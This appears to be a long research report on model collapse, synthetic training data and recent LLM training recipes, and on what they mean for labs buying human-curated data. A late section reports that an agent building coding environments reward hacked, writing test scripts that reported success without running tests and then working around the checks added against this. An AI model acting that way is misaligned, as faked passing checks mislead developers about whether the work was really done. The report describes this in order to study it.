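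Shumailov and colleagues proved that when each generation estimates both the mean and the spread of a bell curve, the expected distance from the original curve grows forever under replacement. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proves that almost every individual sequence of models nevertheless settles down. The spread shrinks, and once the generated values are nearly identical, there is little randomness left to move the mean. A few extreme sequences drive up the expected distance. A real lab has only one sequence of models, so its models would more likely settle on something narrow and wrong than drift endlessly.

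Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average performance will not collapse, that models will lose some rare data, and that the benefit of extra data may change in ways nobody can yet describe. Schaeffer was a lead author of the accumulation experiments and so is not neutral, but the argument that nobody deletes the internet after each training run is hard to dispute. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) says that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible, but this also assumes that earlier data and models are deleted. A lab that has kept its original data and an older model can go back to them.

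### Many models and less human text

Most early experiments trained a single model on its own output. In practice, several companies' models train on a web that contains output from all of them. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines this unintentional exchange of data.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) describes such exchanges as a network, in which an arrow runs from model A to model B if B trains on A's output. It defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model avoids collapse if everything that feeds it, directly or through other models, can be traced back to a stable source. Natural data is a stable source, and so is a model that has stopped training, because its errors can no longer grow.

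Suppose lab A trains its model on human text, and lab B trains only on the output of A's model. Neither model collapses, even though B never uses human text directly. Lab C's model trains only on its own output and collapses. Lab D trains on output from both A and C, and its model collapses too because it keeps taking in C's growing errors. Wu and colleagues proved that one bad source can spoil a model in this way for linear regression and, when datasets are very large, for a broad class of other statistical methods. They also tested the result on small image datasets. Sources are harder to trace when dozens of developers train on one another's output in unknown proportions, but the result suggests that a lab should consider where its synthetic data ultimately comes from, because the share of synthetic data alone can be misleading.

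Shabgahi and colleagues tested what happens as the share of human text in the training data shrinks. Each of six stages added one new portion of human text, while the latest model rewrote all the earlier portions, so the human share fell from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and finally about 15%. They counted how many stages it took for a model's performance to fall below a set threshold, which they call the time to failure. Collapse did not reliably appear in fewer than six stages, even though the oldest portion had by then been rewritten several times. This is a harsher test than true accumulation, which would leave the old human text unchanged.

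They also found a partial remedy that requires no new data. A model gives unusually high probabilities to text it wrote itself, so they changed the training procedure to ignore any token to which the model already gave a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. The models were small (the Llama 3.2 model had about 1 billion weights), and the results depend on the threshold. In a bell-curve version of the test, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the loss of variety, while 0.80 could make the spread grow out of control. Still, it is an example of a training change that reduces the need for human text at almost no cost.

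### AI-written text on the web

How much these results matter for pre-training depends partly on how much of the web models have written. Researchers agree that the amount is substantial, but many papers on collapse cite it as a concern without measuring it. Shabgahi and colleagues mention a 2022 projection by the consulting firm Gartner that machines could produce most new training data by 2030. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in February 2024 that ChatGPT generated about a thousandth as many words each day as people do. That figure is almost three years old and counts all generated words, most of which probably stayed in private conversations, so it is a poor guide to the share of today's web pages that models wrote.

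Even if most new pages were synthetic, a training corpus could still be mostly human, because it can include decades of older pages. Labs can also choose which pages to train on. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 1.5% of the quadrillion that Schaeffer and colleagues give as the total supply of text. A lab with that much to choose from can reject many synthetic pages, if it can recognise them.

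*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to screen an entire text collection of unknown origin. The method measures how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare phrases appear, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The models tend to disagree more about human writing. The method then compares the results with a sample written before AI text was common.

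Screening a collection is easier than judging a single page, because errors on individual pages tend to average out. False alarms are still a problem, since legal, clinical and programming texts are naturally repetitive and can look synthetic. The first threshold that Myakala and colleagues tried flagged clean text four times as often as they intended, and a more careful calculation brought the rate close to the target. They also trained a model on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to the contamination, but removing more text than was actually synthetic risked making the model worse. The experiments were small and in English, so they are weak evidence that contamination is harmless.

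### What this means for spending on people

The mathematics supports the limited claim that a long chain of models needs outside correction, from either real data or a reliable check on the output. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a simple statistical model of language. In that model, training on synthetic data alone always led to collapse, but mixing in real data prevented it if the amount of synthetic data was carefully limited.

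The real data can be old. Labs already hold huge collections of text from before ChatGPT, so setting them aside takes no extra work, as Schaeffer and colleagues note. Wu and colleagues' result means that even a frozen older model can serve as an anchor. Keeping either takes a little storage, and labs don't have to pay anyone for new work.

If a lab does want new data, a small amount in each round can keep the error from growing indefinitely. In the replacement version of the worked case, suppose that 10 of the 100 values in every round are fresh measurements of real people. The error variance then levels off at about 0.053. But over 20 rounds the researcher would have collected 290 real measurements, and using those alone would give an error variance of 0.0034. In this example, real data is much more valuable than unchecked synthetic data, and the best policy is to keep all the real data,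 which reduces how much the researcher needs to buy.

Labs can also get new human data without vendors. Shumailov and colleagues expected records of people using AI systems to become more valuable, and labs collect those records from their own customers. Most of this research is also about web text for pre-training, while vendors mainly serve post-training, where verifiers often screen model outputs. The fear that the web is filling with AI text is therefore not a good reason, on its own, to expect Mercor's revenue to grow.

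The argument for continuing to buy human-curated data is stronger when the world changes. All the calculations above assume a fixed truth. Suppose instead the real average in the worked case rises by 0.05 each round. After 20 rounds it has risen by 1, so the original measurements are off by a squared error of 1.0, five times the error variance from replacement. Laws, software and professional practice change, so a lab that kept all its old data and avoided collapse could still need lawyers and engineers to tell it what has changed. How much it would spend depends on how quickly each field changes and whether the changes appear in public documents, which a lab can often collect without paying an expert.

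Labs also have reason to pay for checks on their raters, because some contractors secretly use chatbots, and buying more ratings does not remove the mistakes those chatbots share. If the formula from Dohmatob and colleagues applies even roughly to preference ratings, the lowest achievable error is proportional to the square of the hidden synthetic share, so cutting that share from 10% to 5% would lower that minimum by 75%. Past a certain point, a lab with this problem gains more from paying people to check whether humans did the ratings than from buying more ratings.

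## Experiments with checked synthetic data

The simulated heights in the worked case would have improved the researcher's estimate if someone who knew the true average had pointed out which batches were too tall. A verifier does something similar in training by checking the model's guesses, which adds information the model did not have.

Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at some kind of programming problem. If a perfect test removes the failures, the next model can train on only the correct attempts and learn to succeed on its first try. An imperfect test helps less. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. At a success rate of 20%, about 83% of the accepted answers are right, but at a success rate of 2%, only 28% are. The same test is therefore much less useful on the hard tasks that labs most want models to learn.

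Even a perfect verifier can only choose among the answers a model produces, and it does not check whether the questions were worth asking.

### Rewriting human text

The simplest way to tie synthetic data to something outside the model is to start from a human-written page. A model rewrites the page as, for example, an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers, and developers add the result to the pre-training data. The new version usually goes unchecked, but the original page limits how far it can stray.

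Kang, Ardalani and colleagues tested this at Meta by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). A small model, Mistral 7B, rewrote ordinary web pages and wrote new "textbooks" from outlines derived from the web. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text alone. A mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text was much better, and with large amounts of data, models trained on it reached the same loss five to ten times faster.

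A finer search put the best mix at about 30% rewritten text and 70% human text. The search tried 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so the 30% is approximate. The exact share may not matter much, since mixtures with one third and two thirds rewritten text did about equally well as the amount of data grew. The textbooks did worse. Training on them alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text, and small models did best when textbooks made up less than 5% of the training data. That fits the theory of model collapse, because a textbook written from an outline depends much more on what the generator already knows than rewritten text does.

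Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found that their model scored best on average when only 20 to 40% of its training text was human and the rest was synthetic. The researchers, mostly at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had small models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, question lists and mathematical word problems. They then trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on each mixture of human and synthetic text and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

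The two studies' results probably differ because they used different tests. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human prose, which favours training on human prose. The benchmarks in the Hugging Face study contain many factual questions, and training on text in the form of questions and tables prepares a model for them. The table format raised one reading-comprehension score by almost 19 points but lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense from 9.25 to 7.66. Without any original web text, only one of the four formats, word problems, beat the best curated web collection.

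Correctness mattered surprisingly little. In a sample of 1,000 word problems from each generator, all of Qwen 3's had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Yet models learned more from SmolLM2's output, which was more varied. Qwen 3 opened 115 of its problems with the same words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Variety can therefore be worth more than accuracy in pre-training, and paying experts to correct rewritten pages would probably be a waste of money.

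Rewriting can also make poor pages useful. Niklaus and colleagues scored 11.82 with good pages alone and 12.99 when they replaced half of them with rewritten poor pages. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that a German model trained only on rewritten poor pages matched models trained on better originals. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports gains of 2 to 3 percentage points over an earlier synthetic dataset at three model sizes, the largest with 8 billion weights. Rewriting is also cheap. The Hugging Face team produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours. At a hypothetical $3 an hour, that is about $44,000, the price of roughly 90 expert-written tasks at $500 each.

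Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how well synthetic rewrites can substitute for additional human text when human text is scarce. They trained a model with 300 million weights on only 200 million tokens of web text, for as long as training helped. With 32 rewrites of every page, it did as well as a model trained on 1.48 times as much real text, and by then adding more rewrites brought almost no further gain. Those rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens, so it took roughly 39 rewritten tokens to match the benefit of one additional real token. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the multiple from 1.48 to 1.64, and inserting model-written explanations between parts of the page raised it to 1.80.

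The model that did the rewriting was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from its wider knowledge. Needing fewer documents hardly matters for web pages, which labs have in abundance. It could matter for scarce material such as company records, where a lab might get the same result with a third fewer documents. The experiment also suggests that a lab that triples its purchased items by rewording them gets much less than three times the value, although labs do this for post-training and Kim and colleagues studied pre-training.

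### Labels from models, crowds, students and experts

A model can also label existing text, which is the work data vendors started with. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of labeller on 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, labellers noted which topics a sentence covered, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive or negative. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the topic.

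Three crowd workers paid £9 an hour labelled each sentence, as did three students who received course credit. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, labelled each sentence five times, and a majority vote decided the final label. The expert, a doctoral student, corrected the dataset's existing labels. Donhauser and colleagues then trained several models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 sentences labelled by two experienced annotators. The scores below are F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the strongest of those models. F1 penalises both missed and wrong labels.

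| Who labelled the training sentences | Easier task | Harder task | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 | £0.41 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 | Course credit |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.9 | 66.2 | About $0.0025 at most |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 | No estimate |

On the easier task, the source of the labels made little difference, and Gemma's labels cost about 200 times less than the crowd's. GPT-5.2 Pro, a leading commercial model, would have cost about $0.36 a sentence, which would have removed most of the saving. On the harder task, the expert's labels were about five points better than Gemma's, but the expert had helped make the original dataset and may have known its conventions better. The only statistically significant overall difference was between the crowd's labels and the students', so the expert's lead is plausible but not firmly established.

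Gemma was also very consistent on the harder task, where its five runs agreed with one another 90% of the time, compared with 72% for the two annotators who made the test and 32% for the crowd. Its labels were still not better than the expert's. A lab that chose a labeller by agreement alone would have picked the wrong one, and would have needed the human-made test set to discover the mistake.

These results help explain why vendors have moved away from simple labelling. Crowd workers cannot compete with a price of a quarter of a cent per sentence. People still had to write the guidelines and make a reliable test, but that takes far fewer hours. However, restaurant reviews are easy material, and the study provides little evidence about the legal or medical judgements that vendors now sell.

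### New questions with checked answers

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, had models write the questions as well. Their method, KITE, runs for five rounds.

1. The model attempts the problems in its training set, and a statistical method from educational testing estimates which skills it lacks.
2. The model writes 2,000 new questions aimed at those skills, with a setting that makes it choose less likely words.
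3. The model answers each question ten times. KITE keeps 500 questions on which the plausible answers disagree to a moderate degree. If the answers all agree, the model has little to learn, and if they differ wildly, the question is probably beyond it.
4. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, supplies checked answers to those 500 questions.
5. A fresh copy of the original model trains on a human-written starting set and all the new questions so far.

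Luo and colleagues applied KITE to five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights and averaged each model's scores on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and other academic subjects. After five rounds, all five models scored slightly higher, by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points, than the same models trained only on the human-written starting set. Qwen 3 4B scored 71.1 before training, 71.9 with the starting set and 72.9 with KITE.

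Two simpler ways of generating questions did worse than the human-written set alone, although GPT-5 mini checked those answers too, so correct answers were not enough. Without guidance, models wrote questions about things they could already do. In one case, training on accumulated synthetic data made a model better at problems about money but worse at algebra. When Luo and colleagues removed the step that identifies weak skills, Llama 3 8B ended up performing slightly worse than it had at the start.

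The models trained only on human data got no new questions in any round, while the KITE models got 2,500. The experiment did not test 2,500 new human-written questions, so it does not show that synthetic questions are better than human ones. KITE also depended on a verifier far more capable than the models it trained, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may be knowledge passed down from GPT-5 mini. A leading lab has no much stronger model to use as a verifier, so it would need tests, proof checkers or people instead. When Luo and colleagues continued training one model for nine rounds, its scores kept rising, but the gains shrank.

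### Models that set their own problems

In *self-play*, a model learns from challenges that it or a copy of it creates. AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, and the rules of each game determined who won. A language model needs another way to judge its results.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Python, a common programming language, to check a model's answers to tasks it wrote itself. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. A task enters training only if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky functions and gives the same result twice.

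The model receives a reward for setting tasks as well as for solving them. The reward for setting a task is one minus the model's success rate on it, or zero if the model solves it in every attempt or in none. A task that it solves in one attempt out of eight therefore gives a reward of 0.875. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted vendors to supply tasks of similar difficulty.

Zhao and colleagues compared their model with others of about 7 billion weights that had trained on tasks curated by people.

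| Model | Curated tasks in RL | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, before RL | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero had the best average because it did well in both coding and mathematics. It was barely ahead of the best coding model in coding, and PRIME-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero were better at mathematics. The models also started from different versions of Qwen2.5, so small gaps are hard to interpret. When both models started from Llama 3.1 8B, the one trained on curated tasks scored 20.5 and the one that set its own tasks scored 19.2. Even so, a model that set its own tasks roughly matched models that used tens of thousands of human-curated ones, and the gain grew with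 size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 13.2 at 14 billion. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar approach to models that search for information and reports that they match or beat strong systems trained on curated questions.

R-Zero, a later system, uses math questions and doesn't rely on Python. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes the questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct, so the vote adds no outside information. If the Solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote, and training pushes the Solver to give it every time. R-Zero also rewards the Challenger most when the top answer gets half of the votes, which is when the vote is least reliable.

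*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked R-Zero on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The paper attributes the fall to a lack of variety in the questions. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording within a batch, but the Challenger could still return to questions from earlier rounds or reword a problem without changing the reasoning it needs, such as by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. The penalty kept falling during training, which suggested that variety was improving, but repetition was rising.

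Their own version stores past questions and compares them by translating each into a short program, which removes surface details such as chickens and cars. It reached 52.6 after five rounds. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) also stores old problems. It draws 20% of each training set from them, using only those that the model solves in some attempts but not all.

Self-play can stall in other ways. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one of two training methods made the Solver's answers to a problem almost identical across attempts. The Solver then solved each problem either every time or never, so the model that wrote the problems could no longer target moderately hard ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, describes a study that found that systems normally collapse if they don't screen their tasks or don't tie their rewards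 to something real.

Code cannot grade an essay, so self-play on open-ended work needs a judge. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used a ready-made reward model. They pointed out that if the judge never changes, the Solver stops improving once it has learned everything the judge can distinguish, so their method trains the judge too. It does this with pairs of answers, assuming in advance which is better. For example, they assume that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a question is better than one written in a single go. *J-Zero* beat the comparison methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 on open-ended tasks. It kept improving for ten rounds, while R-Zero and a similar system declined after two.

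The title of *J-Zero* describes the method as starting "from Zero Data", but its ready-made judge was built with preference data. The researchers also supplied the assumptions about which answer is better, and those assumptions will sometimes be wrong. Ten rounds with small models are not enough to tell whether the method would work for a leading lab. All these systems also started with a model already trained on a large amount of human text and code.

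### Generating software tasks and environments

Absolute Zero needed only one RL environment, Python, and could make any number of tasks in it. Tasks that resemble an engineer's job are harder to generate. A model might break a piece of working code and keep the repair as a task if the project's existing tests then fail. The original code proves that a solution exists, and the tests can check the repair. Programmers already wrote those tests for the project, so the lab doesn't have to pay for them. A model can also write tests, but they may repeat its misunderstanding of what the code should do.

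Some automatically made tasks will be faulty, and the usual screening can increase their share. Suppose a model drafts 10,000 tasks, and 1,000 of them have unreliable tests that pass half the time whatever the code does. If a fifth of the 9,000 sound tasks are of useful difficulty, a filter that keeps tasks with mixed results over eight attempts will keep those 1,800. It will also keep almost all of the unreliable ones, because random results look like moderate difficulty. The faulty share rises from 10% to about 36%.

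The remedy is to run the same solution several times and discard the task if the verdict changes. Absolute Zero checks its programs with two runs, which would catch only half of these faults. Five runs would catch about 94% and reduce the share of faulty tasks to about 3%.

Repeated runs do not reveal reward hacking, because a reliable shortcut passes every time. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools on tasks that a model writes, found that small models sometimes produced tasks that passed the automatic checks but taught the Solver little. It reports that such cases were infrequent, and rarer with stronger models, but warns that its additional checks may miss subtle failures. A lab therefore still needs a person or a separate model to read how the Solver passed. Human-made tasks need this review too, since the sample from SWE-bench Verified had a 59.4% fault rate.

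Screening adds to the cost. At the $7.50 per attempt that Erdil and colleagues estimated, screening a draft with eight attempts costs $60. If one draft in five is usable, each usable task costs $300 before anyone reviews it, which is within the range that labs pay vendors. With the shorter attempts typical of mid-2025, each usable task would cost $60. A lab would also screen the tasks it bought, but would probably discard fewer of them. Automatic generation is therefore likely to replace human task-writing first where attempts are short and tests are reliable.

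A model that can write software can build much of a whole environment, such as a copy of a website, and a lab can check parts of the copy by performing the same actions on both sites and comparing the results. But the lab has no automatic way to find out which tasks people actually do on the site or what they would consider a good result.

### What people supplied, and where it is hard to replace

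| Design | What people had already made | What people added for the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting web text | Web pages and benchmarks | Instructions for the rewriting model |
| Labelling by a model | Reviews and a few labelled examples | Guidelines and a 924-sentence test set |
| KITE | A starting set of problems, and benchmarks | The method for choosing questions |
| Absolute Zero | Text and code behind the base model, Python, and benchmarks | One trivial program that returns its input |
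| J-Zero | Preference data behind the judge, and benchmarks | Assumptions about which answers are better |
| Generated software tasks | Code and its tests | Review for faults and shortcuts |

Most items in the middle column cost a lab little, and researchers did most of the work in the last column themselves, so a lab that copied these designs would have little reason to hire a vendor. The benchmarks, however, need renewing because models eventually outgrow them. They were essential for R-Zero, whose own measure of variety improved as the model got worse. A lab that generates most of its training tasks may therefore still pay experts for tests that it never trains on, though it would need far fewer tests than training tasks.

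Automatic checks work best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify whether an answer is correct. But they cover only what someone thought to specify. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, which is why APEX-SWE has rubrics as well as tests.

In law, medicine and much office work, experts disagree about the right answer. Even the two experienced annotators of restaurant reviews agreed on only 72% of labels in the harder task before discussing their differences. A verifier that matched one of them perfectly would still disagree with the other on more than a quarter of labels. A lab can pay several experts for each judgement, or pay them to write a rubric that settles the disputed points in advance. Either way, each task takes more human work than one checked by a reusable software test.

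Some answers are clear but come too late to be useful for training. Suppose one contract in a hundred leads to a dispute that tests it, on average five years after the parties sign. A lab that wanted 1,000 outcomes would have to follow 100,000 contracts for about five years. Old court cases supply outcomes immediately, but the model may have read about them in pre-training, and the law may have changed since. The lab's best substitute is a lawyer's rubric, which is in effect a prediction of which clauses will hold up. If the prediction is wrong, the lab and the lawyer may not find out for years.

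## Published training recipes

Experiments on small models test what synthetic data can do under controlled conditions, while developers' technical reports describe what teams did when trying to build the best model they could. Some of the newest reports come with the training data and code.

### Earlier recipes that dropped a human input

Anthropic's constitutional AI, from December 2022, replaced human judgements about harmful answers with a model's. Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, which it called a constitution. The model used them to criticise and rewrite its own answers to provocative prompts, and later to choose between pairs of answers. Its choices produced about 183,000 comparisons for training the reward model. People still made about 135,000 comparisons of helpfulness, more than two fifths of the total, and wrote over 40,000 of the provocative prompts.

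Microsoft replaced much of the web text in pre-training for Phi-4, its December 2024 model, with model-generated text. Synthetic documents made up 40% of the training tokens, and rewritten web pages another 15%. Models generated this text from passages of human-written pages, books and code. Microsoft also used GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, as a teacher, though Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

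DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, learned to reason without demonstrations. DeepSeek took a model straight from pre-training and rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek still needed human text for pre-training and problems with known answers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek used demonstrations to train its main model, R1, but only a few thousand.

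### Three recent recipes

*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 375 billion weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers a 550-billion-weight model from NVIDIA, and *GLM-5* (2026) covers a 744-billion-weight model from Z.ai, the Chinese lab also known as Zhipu.

| Input | *K2-Horizon* | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | *GLM-5* |
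|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | 22 trillion tokens for four of the six models, about 10 trillion of them synthetic | 20 trillion tokens; filtered and synthetic web text together make up 49% of the first 15 trillion and 38% of the rest | 28.5 trillion tokens; filters remove synthetic text from the maths and science data |
| Demonstrations | Mostly by Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen models, on tasks built from public files and code | Millions, mostly by DeepSeek, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai models | Conversations, reasoning and coding; people helped to filter the role-play data |
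| Preferences and style | For two small models, pairs drawn from their own repetitive output | A reward model built on an early version of Ultra | Rules, reward models and expert-written answers |
| RL tasks | 38,000 coding environments built by AI agents, and tasks in other fields | Tasks in many fields, including office tasks from a vendor | Over 10,000 coding environments built automatically, and questions written with vendors |
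| Evaluation | Mostly public benchmarks | Mostly public benchmarks | Public benchmarks, users' votes on the website LMArena, and a private test suite |

These developers disagree about synthetic text in pre-training. Z.ai tried to keep it out of its maths and science data. The Abu Dhabi institute generated trillions of tokens and left most of them unchecked, without comparing maths solutions with known answers or running the code. It argues that pre-training teaches the model to predict every token, so a mistake such as "2+2=5" is one bad example among thousands of good ones in the same document. Discarding the document would lose the good examples and reduce variety. This fits the Hugging Face result that models learned more from varied word problems than from correct ones. The argument is weaker for RL, where the whole reward can depend on the final answer.

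Synthetic text probably makes up more than 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens. The institute developed its final mix from one in which about 45% of tokens were reasoning about maths and code, instruction data and examples of behaviours such as planning. Nearly all of that material is synthetic, and 45% of 22 trillion is just under 10 trillion, so the institute's synthetic total seems to leave out the rewritten pages that it counts as web text. It had about 4 trillion tokens of these pages available from NVIDIA's public datasets, so models may well have written more than half of the 22 trillion tokens.

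Small experiments can also point to the wrong mix. The institute tested three mixes on models with 1.5 billion weights. The one with the most instruction data scored 40.5 on average across 13 benchmarks, while the one with the most web text came last with 36.6. The institute then used the trends in its small runs to predict scores for a model with 31 billion weights, and the web-heavy mix came out ahead of the instruction-heavy one, 57.4 to 55.1. It trained its models on a version of the web-heavy mix. The prediction extends far beyond the largest model in the test, but it is a reason for caution about the many synthetic-data experiments that use models with a few billion weights or fewer.

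NVIDIA's legal data shows how developers can reuse expert work to train a new model without any new payment to the experts or a vendor. A Qwen model from Alibaba wrote questions and summaries from court decisions, regulations and contracts. In a test on a smaller model, adding NVIDIA's legal datasets to the last part of pre-training raised the average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. The Qwen model had trouble recognising some types of contract clause, so NVIDIA gave it longer instructions taken from the handbook for a contract dataset that legal experts had labelled years earlier.

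### Demonstrations from other companies' models

Most of the demonstrations that NVIDIA and the Abu Dhabi institute describe came from other companies' models. Researchers call training a model on the output of another, usually stronger, model *distillation*. For Nemotron, DeepSeek's models wrote solutions to 3.7 million maths examples, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote 3.5 million answers to programming-contest problems. For ordinary conversation, NVIDIA took opening prompts from public collections of real users' chats, had GLM-5 write several answers to each, and used a reward model to choose the best.

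People wrote very few of the demonstrations for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the recipe, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which copied part of it, lists the sources of its 2.1 million demonstrations. OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers, supplied 7,132 of these, or about 0.3%. Another 302,406, or 14%, came from WildChat, a collection of conversations in which people wrote the prompts and ChatGPT wrote the answers.

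Olmo 3's preference training also relied on model output. It used delta learning, in which the developer pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and assumes the stronger model's answer is better. J-Zero relied on a similar assumption. Ranking answers this way costs almost nothing, but it can teach a model little about preferences on which people and the stronger model disagree.

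A distilled model benefits from human work that someone else paid for. Moonshot's Kimi K3 generated 220,000 of the office-work records that the Abu Dhabi institute used. If SemiAnalysis is right that Surge sold RL environments to Moonshot, some of Surge's work may have shaped those records, although the institute paid Surge nothing.

Model output can also pass through several developers. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on an NVIDIA dataset written by Qwen and DeepSeek models. Under the dataset's terms, a public model trained on it is subject to some rules in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. Developers therefore have a legal reason to trace the models that produced their data, but no comparable reason to trace the people whose work went into those models.

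This makes counting recipes misleading. If one lab spends $100 million on human-curated data, and ten others train on its model's output and buy nothing, ten of the eleven recipes contain no purchases even though all eleven models depend on the purchased data. If the first lab stopped buying, the other ten would have to find another source of new skills. But if rivals can copy a skill cheaply, the first lab gains less by paying for it, so distillation could reduce total spending even if every lab still relies on human work.

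A model trained on another model's output can sometimes outperform it. NVIDIA trained a specialist model on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, keeping only the maths solutions that another model judged correct using reference answers, and added reinforcement learning. The specialist scored 92.5 on a set of olympiad-style maths problems, against 88.0 for DeepSeek's model at its "high" reasoning setting. It scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, with 32.1 against 34.5. Because NVIDIA checked the maths solutions against reference answers, the specialist's training didn't rely on DeepSeek's model alone.

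The Abu Dhabi institute did something similar with coding tasks that its teacher model had failed. A second model read the reference solution and the hidden tests, then inserted hints into the teacher's reasoning without revealing the answer. The share of tasks with at least one successful attempt rose from 54% to 73%. When the reference solution is a programmer's real fix, the extra information comes from that programmer.

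### Who writes the RL tasks

Some researchers say that people no longer write most RL environments. The published recipes for coding tasks largely agree. The Abu Dhabi institute made its tasks from pull requests, which are code changes that programmers submit to a project for review.

1. Fixed rules remove pull requests that would make poor tasks, such as changes to documentation alone. GPT-OSS-120B scores the rest, and the institute samples a balanced set.
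2. A model rewrites each pull request as an instruction that does not give away the solution.
3. An agent installs the project in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, and writes a script that runs the tests.
4. The institute accepts the environment only if the script fails on the old code and passes with the programmer's fix.
5. A model attempts the task, and a judge model reads the attempt for signs of a broken environment or an unfair test.

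About 64,000 environments passed validation, and the institute used the best 38,000 for RL. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees usually reported, buying 38,000 would have cost $7.6 million to $76 million. This comparison slightly overstates the savings from automation, because vendors' tasks may be harder or more original, and the institute still had to pay for computing and engineers.

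The agent that built the environments also reward hacked. In early runs, it often wrote a script that reported success without running a real test suite. The institute added automatic checks for common tricks, such as a script that only looks for the fix's files. Agents found ways around those checks, so another model now reads each script and a record of its run.

Automation also introduced a fault that no check on individual tasks would catch. In one large set of coding examples, every project sat in a folder called "/workspace". The model learned to look there even when the project was somewhere else. On tasks that did not state the location, it needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. The institute fixed this by varying the folder names and adding a step in which the model checks where it is.

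Other developers have built coding tasks in similar ways. Z.ai's pipeline made over 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, and DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to SemiAnalysis. The raw supply is large, but most of it is filtered out. SemiAnalysis says the public project SWE-rebench began with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, a yield of about 5%. SemiAnalysis also believes that buyers have acquired failed start-ups to make more tasks from their private code.

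Companies still bought help in fields without such a convenient record of solved problems. NVIDIA worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, then used models from MiniMax and Z.ai to write the demonstrations. Z.ai developed maths and science questions with outside annotation vendors, including some that require software tools to answer. It kept questions that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger rival models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

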